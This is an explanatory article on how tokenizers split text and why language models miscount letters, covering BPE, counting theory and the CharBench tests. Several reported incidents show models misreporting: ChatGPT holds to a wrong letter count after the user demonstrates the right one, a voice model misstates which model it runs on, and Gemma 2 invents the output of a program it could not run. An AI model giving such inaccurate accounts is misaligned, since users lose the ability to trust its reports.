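# Tokenization and the limits of how language models perceive text

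## What a tokenizer does to text

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a computer program that takes in text and calculates what text is likely to follow. The calculation works on numbers, so the text must first be converted into numbers. For nearly every current model, a separate, fixed program called the tokenizer does this. It cuts the text into chunks called tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, single characters or single bytes (the unit in which computers store text). It then replaces each token with its number in a long list called the vocabulary, and the model receives only these numbers, not the letters.

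Researchers have blamed tokenization for a family of odd errors in otherwise capable systems: miscounted letters, bad spelling, weak rhymes, wrong sums, and bizarre output triggered by certain rare tokens. In the best-known case, even the largest models used to answer "two" when asked how many r's are in "strawberry". *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, gives the usual explanation that the model never received the word as a sequence of letters. People who accept this still disagree about how much it matters. Some consider the errors a quirk of the input format, while others think they show that models take in text in a way no human reader does. Judging between these views requires a fairly exact idea of what the tokenizer does.

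### Building a vocabulary by merging pairs

Most vocabularies come from byte-pair encoding, or BPE. Philip Gage published it in 1994 as a way to compress data, and Rico Sennrich and colleagues adapted it to machine translation in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015). Starting from single characters, a program counts every pair of neighbouring units in a large body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new unit, adds that unit to the vocabulary, and counts again. In Sennrich's version, pairs never cross a word boundary, and the developer chooses only the number of merges.

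Suppose a text contains only five different words: "her" six times, "berry" four times, "law" four times, "raw" three times and "straw" twice. Their ten different letters make up the starting vocabulary. The most common pair of adjacent letters is e and r, which appears ten times, once in every "her" and every "berry".

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | The five words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
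| 1 | e + r | 10 | h·er, b·er·r·y, l·a·w, r·a·w, s·t·r·a·w |
| 2 | a + w | 9 | h·er, b·er·r·y, l·aw, r·aw, s·t·r·aw |
| 3 | h + er | 6 | her, b·er·r·y, l·aw, r·aw, s·t·r·aw |
| 4 | r + aw | 5 | her, b·er·r·y, l·aw, raw, s·t·raw |

Four merges bring the vocabulary to fourteen tokens and shorten the text from 69 units to 39. Frequency alone determines the merges, so "er" becomes a token just as "her" does, even though "er" means nothing.

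Suppose the tokenizer is then given "strawberry", a word that was not in the training text. It splits the word into letters and applies the merges in the order it learned them, as *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16* (2016) describes. The first merge turns the word into s·t·r·a·w·b·er·r·y. The second joins a and w. The third requires an h, so it does not apply, and the fourth makes "raw". The result is s·t·raw·b·er·r·y, which is seven tokens. If the ten letters in the vocabulary are numbered 1 to 10 alphabetically and the merged tokens are numbered 11 to 14, the model receives 7, 8, 14, 2, 11, 6, 10. The word's three r's are in tokens 14, 11 and 6, but those numbers do not show that the tokens share a letter.

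Real tokenizers do the same thing on a much larger scale. The Edinburgh group, for example, learned 89,500 merges for each pair of languages. Many tokenizers also start from bytes instead of characters. A byte is a number from 0 to 255. In UTF-8, the standard way of storing text, an English letter takes one byte, an accented letter takes two, and most Chinese characters take three. A vocabulary that includes all 256 bytes can represent any text, since in the worst case the tokenizer can encode it one byte at a time.

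### From letters to embeddings

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, uses a tokenizer called cl100k_base with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. The tokenizer receives the word "strawberry" as ten bytes: 115 for s, 116 for t, 114 for r, and so on. The byte 114 appears three times, so any program could count the r's at this stage. The tokenizer then splits the word into "str", "aw" and "berry" and outputs their token numbers, 496, 675 and 15717.

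The model uses each token number to look up one row of a large table. That row is the token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token in all later computation. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, trained a series of models with GPT-4's tokenizer. In the largest model, each embedding is 1,536 numbers long, and the table contains about 154 million of the model's 918 million parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training.

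The rows start out random. Training on a very large amount of text gradually adjusts them towards values that help the model predict the next token, so the row for "berry" comes to reflect the contexts in which that token appears. Training doesn't encode the token's spelling directly, so the row reflects spelling only to the extent that it helps prediction somewhere in the training text.

A model can learn which letters a token contains from several kinds of training text. Commenters on *LLMs Can't See Pixels or Characters*, an essay that Brendan Long posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025, gave examples including misspellings, the same word in capitals and in lower case, and program code that splits a word at a given letter. Long agreed and amended his essay, which had first claimed that a model could only answer the strawberry question by memorizing the number of r's. He still maintained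 that, however a model answers, it has to rely on something it learned in training about the token, because the letters are not in the input.

### One word, many cuts

How a tokenizer splits text also depends on what surrounds a word. English tokenizers usually attach each space to the word that follows it, so ordinary sentences need no separate tokens for spaces. Many words therefore have two entries in the tokenizer's vocabulary, one with the space and one without. The programmer Simon Willison gives an example from the tokenizer of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, where "The" at the start of a sentence is token 464 and " the" in the middle of one is token 262.

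How a tokenizer splits "strawberry" depends on the word's capitalization and on the space or punctuation before it. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, uses a newer tokenizer called o200k_base, which the GPT-5 series also used, according to Docs.rs' *tiktoken-rs 0.11.0*, the documentation of a programming library. In this tokenizer, the lower-case word with a space in front is one token, number 101830. Long prints the eight numbers GPT-4o receives for the question "How many R's are in strawberry?", and 101830 is the seventh. Without the leading space, the word becomes three tokens, and in capitals with the space it becomes four. In GPT-4's older tokenizer, the lower-case word starts with "str", the capitalized word with "Str", and the word after an opening bracket with "(str", which are three unrelated entries in the vocabulary.

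Rabe and colleagues found the word "apple" eleven times in GPT-4's vocabulary, with different combinations of capitals and leading characters. They do not consider this an error, since a model has to be able to tell the variants apart, but the model must learn the spelling of the same word many times. The problem is worse in languages with more word endings. The forms of the German adjective "hoch" (high) use 19 different tokens, not counting capitalized forms or compounds. According to *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* (2026), Chai and colleagues found in 2024 that variants of a word that differ only in capitals get unrelated representations. Several groups have proposed tokenizers that avoid the duplication, but few developers of modern models have adopted them.

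Different tokenizers also split the same word differently. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026) shows that Meta's Llama 3 has "running" as one token and "RUNNING" as two, "RUN" and "NING". Google's Gemma 2 keeps "RUNNING" whole, but its successor, Gemma 3, splits it. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) shows that "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes four to nine tokens, depending on the model. So when someone reports that a model miscounted the letters in a word, the result holds for that model with that tokenizer, and for the exact way the word was written in the question. Even putting quotation marks around the word may change the tokens the model receives.

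### Why developers cut text this way

Language models use tokens instead of bytes mainly to reduce computation. They relate each token to the others through an operation called attention, which takes work that grows with the square of the text's length. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that byte sequences are on average at least four times as long as token sequences. At four times the length, attention takes roughly sixteen times as much computation. Tokens that are mostly words and parts of words, known as subwords, also each carry more information than a single letter. A model that uses such tokens is called a subword model.

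*The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling* (Lee, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares how much computation ordinary left-to-right models need to predict text equally well when trained on subwords and on raw bytes. The byte models needed 7.9 times as much computation as the subword models to reach a modest level of prediction, and 2.3 times as much to reach a better level, which takes more training. Lee and colleagues extrapolate that the two kinds would need equal computation at about 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations, roughly six times their largest training budget.

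Their measure is bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode one byte of text. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that this measure favors some tokenizers over others, though many researchers treat it as neutral. Even among untrained models, it ranks some tokenizers higher because a vocabulary built from common strings already fits common text. The ratios of 7.9 and 2.3 therefore describe efficiency at compressing text, not ability. The direction of the difference still holds on test questions. Lee and colleagues compared a subword model of 717 million parameters with a byte model of 180 million, sizes that require the same amount of computation. Across seven sets of questions, the subword model averaged 46.2% correct and the byte model 41.7%.

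A larger vocabulary encodes text in even fewer tokens, but it requires a larger table and includes more entries that rarely appear in training. Developers have mostly accepted these drawbacks and adopted larger vocabularies. GPT-2's vocabulary had about 50,000 tokens, GPT-4's had about 100,000, Llama 3's has 128,000 and Gemma 3's has 262,000.

In December 2025 Minixhofer and colleagues, who were building a model that reads bytes, wrote that all leading language models still relied exclusively on subwords, and in May 2026 Lee and colleagues called subwords part of the standard recipe. Developers do still change how their tokenizers split text. In *Claude Opus 4.7*, the announcement of a model released in April 2026, Anthropic said it had changed the tokenizer to improve how the model processes text, and that the same input could now produce 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens. In *Claude Token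 Counter, now with model comparisons*, Willison measured 1.46 times as many for one text. Customers pay by the token, so Anthropic evidently thought splitting text more finely was worth some expense.

### Answering at once and writing out steps

A language model produces its reply one token at a time. For each new token, the numbers pass once through a fixed stack of layers, and the resulting token joins the input for the next pass. If the model answers the strawberry question at once, a single pass has to retrieve whatever training has stored about the spelling of token 101830, pick out the r's, and add them up. If it first writes the word letter by letter, each letter becomes a separate token in the input, which later passes can use. A commenter under Long's essay tried this on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, telling it to put each letter on its own line and keep a running count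 of the r's. The model reached the correct total of three even though it had marked the letter a as the first r, so a correct total doesn't prove that the written steps produced it. Newer models often write out steps without being asked, and developers sell this as an adjustable feature. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the page for the company's flagship of September 2026, lists five levels of reasoning effort. Any claim that a model can or cannot count letters therefore has to specify whether the model answers at once or writes out steps first.

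### Two views of the failures

Here, "perception" means what information reaches a system and in what units. A thermostat perceives temperature in this sense, and the definition leaves open whether a language model experiences anything.

According to the interface view, the failures come from the input format and are weak evidence about the model's cognition. A commenter on Long's essay argued that someone who hears the word "strawberry" can't see its letters either, but still answers the question because she knows how to spell and count. The commenter added that even old models could spell and count, and combined the two when told to, but by default they answered immediately.

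On the perception view, the failures show that models take in text in a fundamentally unhuman way. Its defenders point out that a model builds everything it learns on these units. Another commenter in the same discussion granted that a trained model can always be given single letters, but said this is not the same as training it on letters, just as a person blind from birth does not see normally the day after an operation. He added that a tool for enlarging single letters would miss most of what a reader gets from writing. For example, judging whether two words rhyme well enough for a poem takes a feeling for spelling and sound across the whole language.

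Both sides agree that the token number does not contain the letters, and both can explain why models do better when they spell a word out first. On the interface view, this shows that the model already had the knowledge, while on the perception view, the model needs an extra step to get letters that a reader can simply see. The two views predict different results on three kinds of test.

| Test | Interface view predicts | Perception view predicts |
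|---|---|---|
| Change only the format, for instance by putting spaces between the letters, and leave the model alone | The failures vanish, or nearly | Simple counting improves, but errors remain wherever a task draws on spelling across many words |
| Look beyond letter tasks | Trouble stays with tasks that depend on the characters inside tokens | Trouble also turns up in rhyme, wordplay and the handling of unusual spellings |
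| Train the model better, with the same tokenizer | The failures fade, since the spellings of 100,000 tokens are a small thing to learn | Progress is patchy, good on familiar words and questions and poor on their neighbours |

The third test is easy to get wrong. The strawberry question has been all over the internet for years, so a model that now answers it correctly may have memorized the answer. Only less well-known words and tasks are informative. Each view could also be partly right. The interface view, for example, could be right about counting and wrong about rhyme.

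They also assume that tokenization causes the errors, which may be false. *CharBench* (2025), a set of tests on counting letters and locating them by position, calls this a common conjecture and checks it against a range of models. In the counting tasks, accuracy depended strongly on how many times the letter occurred in the word, and more weakly on how the tokenizer had split the word. A model that makes more errors as the count rises has some difficulty with counting itself, and would still have it if each letter were a separate token.

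## What theory says tokens can and cannot hide

To say how many r's are in "strawberry", a model that receives tokens must have learned which letters each token contains, and it must then retrieve those letters and count the r's. A mistake at any step can produce a wrong answer. The model has to learn and retrieve the letters only because of tokenization. It would still have to count even if every letter were its own token, and transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, have some trouble counting.

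### The list the model never receives

Tokenization preserves the text. Anyone who has the token numbers and the vocabulary can look up each number, join the pieces and recover the original string. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024) defines a tokenizer so that decoding an encoded string must always return the same string. Real tokenizers come very close to this. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a small exception, tokenizers that first convert different byte encodings of the same character into one standard form.

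The model, however, never receives the vocabulary. To count the r's directly from GPT-4's three token numbers for "strawberry", it needs some equivalent of a table with one row for each token and one column for each letter. In the r column, the row for "str" has a 1, the row for "aw" has a 0 and the row for "berry" has a 2. The answer is the sum of the three entries:

1 + 0 + 2 = 3

For a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and the 26 English letters, the table has 5.2 million entries. Most are zero, since a five-letter token can have nonzero entries in at most five of the 26 columns. The table is small enough for a model with hundreds of millions of parameters to store, but its entries are difficult to learn because training text seldom states them outright.

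When tokens are longer, a model has fewer letter counts to add up but more to memorize about each token. If "strawberry" is a single token, as it can be for GPT-4o, the model must have learned either that it contains three r's or how it is spelled, so that it can count them. The spelling is more useful because a table of letter counts leaves out their order, so "on" and "no" have identical entries. A model with only a perfect table of counts could give the number of r's in "strawberry" and still be unable to spell the word, name its third letter or write it backwards.

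We have to measure how much of this a particular model has learned and whether it can use it in a single pass. Theory is more useful for working out what a token model already implies about letters and how hard the adding is.

### Getting byte probabilities out of a token model

A token model gives a probability for every possible next token. In principle, these probabilities also determine the probability of every possible next byte. Several groups have written programs that calculate the byte probabilities without retraining the model, mainly to fix a practical fault called the prompt boundary problem.

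Hayase and colleagues give an example from OLMo2-1B, a small open model. After the prompt "Hello", the model gives " world" a probability of about 3%. If the prompt is instead "Hello wor", the model gives the missing "ld" a probability of only about 0.05%, so the extra letters make the expected word sixty times less likely. This happens because the tokenizer always encodes " world" as a single token, so in training the model never saw the token " wor" followed by the token "ld". Programmers run into the problem when they ask a model to complete code from the middle of a name. It also affects Chinese, where a token can span several words, so even a prompt that ends with a complete word can stop in the middle of a token.

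*Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (Phan, Amos and colleagues, 2024) reduces the problem to a case small enough to work out by hand. Texts contain only the letters A and B, and the vocabulary has three tokens: AA, A and B. Suppose an A is followed by another A 70% of the time. The tokenizer merges any two adjacent A's, so in the training data a single-A token never comes directly before another A. If the prompt is "A", the tokenizer turns it into the single-A token, and the model gives a second A a probability of zero instead of the correct 70%.

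We can calculate the right answer from the model's own probabilities. Of all texts that start with A, 70% start with the token AA and 30% with the token A. Only the first group has a second A, so the probability of a second A is 70%. The mistake was to treat the end of the prompt as the end of a token.

The general method works the same way. A program lists the token sequences that cover the prompt, meaning they spell out all of it and only the last token may run past its end. It groups these sequences by the byte that follows the prompt, adds up the probabilities in each group, and divides each sum by the total. For "Hello wor", the list now includes "Hello" + " world", which contributes its probability to the letter l.

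The number of covering sequences can grow exponentially with prompt length. For random 100-character passages, Hayase and colleagues estimate that the exact method of Vieira and colleagues would need about 10³⁰ tokens of computation. Vieira's group therefore also offers an approximation that keeps only the most likely sequences. Hayase's method discards every sequence that the tokenizer would never produce. This leaves only one way to tokenize almost all the prompt, with a few branches at the end, and the correction adds an average of 0.72 tokens to the 23.5 the model would have processed anyway.

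Hayase and colleagues cut 100,000 English documents at random points and had OLMo2-1B predict the next character. The model was right 29.5% of the time with the usual tokenization and 81.6% of the time with the correction. Its parameters were the same in both conditions. The interface view is correct for this failure, since the model had the relevant knowledge and the way the prompt was cut kept the model from using it.

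These methods are exact only under certain conditions. Phan and colleagues prove that a token model and its byte-level counterpart give every complete text the same probability, but they assume that the token model never produces a sequence its tokenizer would not. Trained models sometimes produce such sequences. When Hayase and colleagues ruled them out in two OLMo2 models, the prediction error changed by less than 0.03%, though they acknowledge that other researchers disagree about whether such sequences are negligible.

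A converted model still receives tokens rather than letters, because the conversion works on its output. The program that does the conversion has the vocabulary list. Even when the model writes "strawberry" one byte at a time, the program regroups the bytes into ordinary tokens before feeding them back to the model. Spelling a word out is different, because the separators keep each letter as its own token.

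The conversion also preserves the model's errors. Suppose a model answers "two" to the strawberry question 60% of the time, and the question ends at a normal token boundary. The converted model must also answer "two" 60% of the time, because the method is designed to leave the probabilities of texts unchanged. So tokens don't restrict which probabilities a model can assign to texts, but they affect what it has to learn before it can assign good ones.

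### How a transformer can count

Suppose every letter is a separate token, so the model only has to count, not learn spelling. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) points out that a layer with no information about positions gives the same output for a list and for the same list written twice. This is because attention takes weighted averages, and repeating the list doubles every count but leaves the averages unchanged. Such a layer can work out what fraction of the letters are r's, but it needs the list's length to get the number. Most models do receive information about positions, which removes this obstacle.

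Yehudai and colleagues then analyze the simple task of counting how often the last token in a list occurs in that list, which has *n* tokens drawn from a vocabulary of *m*. They describe two ways a single-layer transformer can do this.

One way to count tokens is to build a histogram. If each embedding has at least as many numbers as there are different tokens, each token can have its own position in the embedding. Averaging the embeddings then gives each token's share of the list, and multiplying by the list's length gives an exact count, however long the list is. Once the vocabulary is at least twice the size of the embedding, the tokens' embeddings have to overlap, and on some lists the error is at least of the order of the square root of the list's length. An embedding of 1,536 numbers, the size used in Rabe's largest model, has room for separate positions for 26 letters but not for 100,000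 tokens.

The other way uses attention to pick out matching tokens. Suppose the ten letters of "strawberry" are followed by an r as the query. The last r attends only to the four r's, including itself, so each receives a weight of 1/4. The network then has to turn 1/4 into 4. This works with much smaller embeddings, but the part of the network that inverts the weight must grow in proportion to the length of the list, which is a real problem for a list of 100,000 tokens but trivial for a ten-letter word.

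Both are constructions, so they prove that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Kozachinskiy et al., 2025) proves a much broader result of the same kind. Transformers can express any property of a text that can be written as a combination of polynomial inequalities in its token counts. This covers much harder tasks than counting r's, such as checking whether the number of a's times the number of b's exceeds the square of the number of c's.

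### What the impossibility results rule out

Yehudai and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the error for transformers of any depth. If a list contains *N* copies of one token followed by a query, then for some such list

error ≥ N/2 − (H·K₁·K₂)ᴸ · R / (m^(1/d) − 1)

Here *L* is the number of layers, *H* the number of parallel attention operations in each layer, *d* the number of entries in each embedding, and *R* the greatest distance of any embedding from zero. K₁ and K₂ are upper limits on how much the two main parts of a layer can magnify a small difference in their input.

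The proof starts from two token embeddings that lie close together, which must exist when there are many tokens and few dimensions. If a list is filled with copies of one of these tokens, the correct count is roughly *N* when the query is that token and zero when the query is its neighbour. But the two inputs are nearly identical, so a network that can amplify small differences only by a limited amount must give nearly the same answer to both.

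The theorem's guarantee depends on those limits. With a vocabulary of 100,000, embeddings of 1,536 numbers with *R* equal to 1, and 24 layers that can each at most double a difference, the term after the minus sign is about 2.2 billion. The theorem then guarantees an error only when the list is more than four billion tokens long, so it doesn't show that a model must make errors on a ten-letter word. Yehudai and colleagues conclude that large vocabularies force the parameters to grow until exact counting is practically unlearnable, but the last step of that argument rests on their experiments, not on the theorem.

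They have a firmer result for a harder task, finding how often the most frequent token in a list occurs. A one-layer transformer can do this only if the product of its embedding length, number of attention operations and bits of precision grows with the length of the list or the size of the vocabulary, whichever is smaller. This holds however large the parameters are, but the result covers only one-layer transformers, and language models have dozens of layers.

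Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch with embeddings of 16, 32 or 64 numbers and vocabularies of 16 to 512 tokens. Errors rose as the vocabulary grew, until the models did no better than guessing the average count. Longer embeddings, more layers and more attention operations delayed this but did not prevent it. The researchers describe a sharp transition when the number of tokens in the vocabulary exceeds the length of the embedding, though they also call the decline steady.

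They then tested four small language models from 2024, with 2 to 4 billion parameters: Llama 3.2, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5 Mini. They gave each model lists of 5 to 30 whole numbers and asked for an immediate answer to how often one of the numbers occurred. Errors increased with list length in all four, though much less in Qwen and Phi, whose training had included more code, mathematics or synthetic logic problems. This is good evidence that small models count badly when they answer immediately, but weaker evidence for the crowding theory. The lists contained at most eight different numbers, and the theorem implies only that some two tokens in the whole vocabulary lie close together, not that the tokens for 2, 4 and 7 do. The tests also used only ten lists for each setting, and much larger models remain untested.

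### Learning to count further than the training data

A child who can count to fifty and knows the next number words can usually keep counting. In *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, Chang and Bisk (2024) tested whether transformers can do the same. They trained models of one, two and four layers on lists of up to 50 items and tested them on lists of 51 to 100. They made every number a single token to keep tokenization from affecting the results.

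In the main task, the model counted the items in each list from a given starting number. It might start at 40 and count 50 items to reach 90, so it could learn the number words up to 100 without ever counting more than 50 items. In another task, the list mixed ten kinds of item and the model had to keep a separate count of each. No kind occurred more than ten times, even in the longer test lists. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the longer lists for four-layer models that differed in how they received position information.

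| Position information | Counting on from a given number | Separate counts of ten kinds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 100 |
| Fixed wave patterns | 48.6 | 100 |
| A learned embedding for each position | 51.9 | 100 |
| Rotation of the attention inputs | 98.9 | 52.5 |
| A single number | 83.8 | 98.2 |

All of these models scored above 99% on lists no longer than those in training. Most had therefore learned to count to 50 without learning a rule that continues past it. Even the rotation model, the apparent exception, failed when Chang and Bisk tested it on lists four times as long as those in training. These figures are the best of five training runs, so they overstate how well the models typically do. Older recurrent networks, which read one item at a time and update a running state, mostly solved the same tasks perfectly with a single layer.

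The task with ten kinds of item is closer to counting letters, since a word contains several different letters and few of them occur more than three or four times. Transformers did this task well at the lengths they had trained on. But Chang and Bisk trained each model only on counting, for hundreds of thousands of steps, and tested no language model trained on ordinary text. Their results show that a small transformer can learn to count over the range a word requires, but not that it will learn to do so by predicting web pages.

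### Counting one step at a time

People usually count by adding one for each item. *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023) explains that a transformer with *N* layers can perform at most *N* sequential operations in a single pass, so it cannot count past *N* this way. The histogram and the attention method avoid this limit because they handle all the items at once.

Writing out the steps removes the limit, since each new token brings another pass. Zhang, Cao and You argue in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) that a transformer that writes its running count can count perfectly under ideal assumptions. These include carrying out every step correctly, which small models often fail to do. When Yehudai and colleagues let Gemma 2 write out its reasoning, its errors still grew with the length of the list. On one list of 25 numbers,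 it wrote a program to do the counting, could not run it, and made up an output of 10 when the answer was 11. On another, it went through the items one by one, inserted a 2 that was not in the list, and counted seven instead of six.

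## Tests of letter counting and spelling

### What users have posted

Asking how many r's are in "strawberry" became a popular way to embarrass chatbots in the summer of 2024. *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, collected several wrong answers that people had put online. In a conversation from the magazine Inc, ChatGPT answered that the word has two r's. When the user spelled it out in groups of letters and counted three, ChatGPT replied that this was a clever way of splitting up the word, but that it still had only two. The novelist John Scalzi wrote that another chatbot would accept the right number after some argument, then go back to the wrong one when he asked again in the same conversation.

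Readers of the blog tried the question and got mixed results. One got an answer of one r from GPT-3.5 and, by adding one r at a time, could get the model to raise its answer to seven. Another got the right answer from ChatGPT. A third used Google's Gemini, which displayed alternative drafts of its answer. One draft was correct on the first try, but every draft was wrong on the second.

One reader thought "two" might be a sensible answer, since a person who asks is probably unsure about the end of "strawberry", not about the r in "straw". That could explain ChatGPT's first reply in the Inc conversation, but not why it kept answering two after the user had counted all three r's.

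On 28 April 2026, OpenAI announced on X that ChatGPT could "at long last" count the r's in "strawberry". Users soon replied that it found only one r in "cranberry", which has three. 9to5Google's *ChatGPT finally knows how many ‘R’s are in ‘strawberry’* reports that ChatGPT gave this answer repeatedly. The reporter for TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass…* (2026) tried "cranberry" on GPT-5.5 and got an answer of two.

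Both outlets suggested that OpenAI might have hard-coded the strawberry answer. Neither offers proof, and the model may have memorized the answer in training. Cambridge Mathematics' *Can AI really do maths or is it just guessing cleverly* describes a similar pattern in other models, which count the r's in "strawberry" correctly but fail when someone misspells the word on purpose. That also looks like memorization, but a misspelling changes the tokens too, which could cause the error instead.

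In May 2026, AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with Google's search results, miscounted letters, giving two p's in "Google" and one r in "poop". Shrivastava relays these examples from the news site TechCrunch in *Google AI Overviews draws criticism after failing to spell basic words*, along with misspellings such as "journadism" for "journalism". The system also gave the correct number of p's in the surname Trump but then spelled it "Trpum". Google told TechCrunch that counting within words was a known challenge for language models and that it was working on the problem.

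The same feature had struggled with spelling more than a year earlier. Language Log's *AI Overview jokes* (2025) describes its answers to the question of which chemical elements end in "um" but not in "ium". AI Overviews named aluminum as the only one, and a later answer suggested there were none. Both answers are wrong because platinum also qualifies.

Some of these errors happen when the model retrieves or writes the spelling, before it counts anything. "Journadism" has as many letters as "journalism", but one of them is wrong.

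A video from September 2026 shows nearly the reverse, with ChatGPT spelling a word correctly and then giving the wrong letter count. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes how a content creator called Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many e's are in "seventeen". It answered three, then spelled the word aloud with all four e's and repeated that there were three. Husk objected several times and got the same answer.

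The voice also said it was running on GPT-6. An OpenAI employee told Husk that voice mode used an older model, GPT-Live-1, which could pass questions on to more powerful models but had not done so in the video. Husk asked why a user's objections didn't trigger a handoff, and the employee called it a good point.

The model answered "three" before it spelled the word, so the spelling couldn't inform that answer. This order may explain the error. Training to continue text plausibly may also have made the model likelier to stay consistent with its earlier replies. The video therefore doesn't show what GPT-Live-1 would have answered if it had spelled the word first.

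### What a screenshot cannot show

Screenshots rarely show which model produced an answer. Husk's video includes an explicit statement about which model was used, but it came from the system itself, and an OpenAI employee contradicted it. Screenshots also leave out any hidden instructions, and often the earlier messages and whether the model was set to write out its reasoning before replying.

Nor does it show how many times the user tried. Chatbots usually choose among likely next tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers, as it did in the Gemini drafts. Two reporters got different results when they checked another OpenAI claim, that ChatGPT could now solve a riddle about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. ChatGPT got it right for 9to5Google but still told TechRadar's reporter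 to walk.

People also post mistakes because they are funny, and they rarely post correct counts. Even if a model gets 90% of words right, someone who tries ten words has roughly a 65% chance of finding at least one error. Screenshots show that errors occur, but to measure how often they occur, and on which words, researchers have to choose the words before they see the answers.

### CharBench

*CharBench*, by Omri Uzan of Stanford University and Yuval Pinter of Ben-Gurion University, is the largest test of this kind. They drew 175,000 strings from a collection of ordinary text, spread evenly across lengths from four to ten characters. A program put the strings into template questions and worked out the answers.

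There are four kinds of question. In two of them, the model counts either how many times one letter appears in a word (such as "s" in "mississippi") or how many different letters the word contains (five in "balloon"). In the other two, it gives the position of a letter's first or last occurrence. Positions start from zero, so the first "e" in "cheese" is at position 2 and the last "n" in "cinnamon" is at position 7.

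Uzan and Pinter instructed the model to reply with only the final number, so *CharBench* measures what a model can do without writing the word out first. They also turned off the random choice among likely tokens so that luck couldn't affect the score. These are the percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Count one letter | Count different letters | Find first position | Find last position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
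| GPT-4o | 89.5 | 65.5 | 64.7 | 63.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.5 | 47.3 | 42.9 | 27.1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 79.1 | 52.1 | 29.0 | 20.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.5 | 57.3 | 57.9 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 81.2 | 44.8 | 54.2 | 41.0 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 61.9 | 43.1 | 34.1 | 20.7 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 71.7 | 30.6 | 20.8 | 15.9 |
| Average | 77.3 | 48.0 | 43.6 | 32.4 |

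The famous question is the easiest of the four. Models do much worse at locating a letter, and every model does worse on the last position than on the first.

Some of that gap probably comes from the questions themselves. Most letters occur only once or twice in a short word, so a guess at the count has a good chance of being right, while a position in a ten-letter word has ten possible values. Positions are also numbered from zero, so a model that locates the letter correctly but counts from one will be wrong every time. Uzan and Pinter found that models tended to give positions that were too high when they looked for the last occurrence. Counting from one would produce this error, but so would guessing that the letter is near the end of the word.

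The counting scores also suggest that some models may be guessing. Mistral is a tenth the size of Llama 3.3 and does worse on the other three tasks, yet beats it by almost ten points at counting one letter. Mistral's errors were also strongly concentrated on letters that occur several times. A model that often answered "one" without counting would show both patterns.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) tested small models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families on letter counting. They scored close to 33%, the score expected from random guessing. The Gemma and Qwen models gave the same number almost every time, typically 1, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the possible counts. A model that always answers 1 can look competent on ordinary words but will fail once the test includes enough repeated letters. It would also give the wrong answer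 that "poop" contains one r, as AI Overviews did, though nobody has shown that AI Overviews made the error this way.

GPT-4o's results are harder to attribute to guessing. It found the last position of a letter 63% of the time, in strings with between four and ten possible answers. A model with no knowledge of the letters in its tokens could not have done so this often. A common explanation of these errors is therefore right only about the model's input. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told TechCrunch, in a remark quoted in PC Gamer's *There are two 'P's in the word Google*, that a model has one encoding for what "the" means but "does not know about 'T' 'H' 'E'".

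### What the correlations can support

Uzan and Pinter then tested whether the way the tokenizer split a word affected the model's accuracy. They marked each answer as right or wrong and correlated this with several properties of the question. A correlation of zero means that the property doesn't help predict accuracy, and a negative one means that accuracy falls as the property rises. This table gives some of the results for counting one letter and finding its last position.

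| Property | Counting, average of seven models | Counting, GPT-4o | Last position, average | Last position, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the word | −0.21 | −0.10 | −0.19 | −0.18 |
| Size of the correct answer | −0.31 | −0.34 | 0.07 | −0.13 |
| Number of tokens in the word | −0.05 | 0.01 | −0.04 | 0.02 |
| Length of the token holding the letter | – | – | −0.15 | −0.26 |

Counting letters is about as hard in a word of three tokens as in a word of one, and the size of the correct answer matters most. GPT-4o's accuracy at finding a letter in a word depends most on the length of the token that contains the letter. Uzan and Pinter conclude that longer tokens make the positions of their letters harder to identify.

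The effects are modest. Token length accounts for about 7% of the variation (the square of the correlation) in GPT-4o's success at finding last positions. The conclusion also depends heavily on GPT-4o. Across seven models and two position tasks, token length was the property with the strongest correlation in only four of the fourteen cases, and two of those four were GPT-4o's. In GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3, success at finding a letter's last occurrence depended far more on how near the end of the word it was. Those models seem to have often guessed a position near the end, so their results don't provide much evidence about the effect of tokens.

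*CharBench* also compares different words with each other, rather than the same word split in different ways. Words that contain long tokens are longer on average, because a word must be at least as long as any token in it. Their long tokens are also likely to be common strings. One would expect a model to know common strings better, which makes the drop in accuracy for long tokens more striking, but the greater length of the words makes it less so. An experiment that gave GPT-4o "strawberry" once as a single token and once as "str", "aw" and "berry" would avoid this problem, because only the tokenization would change.

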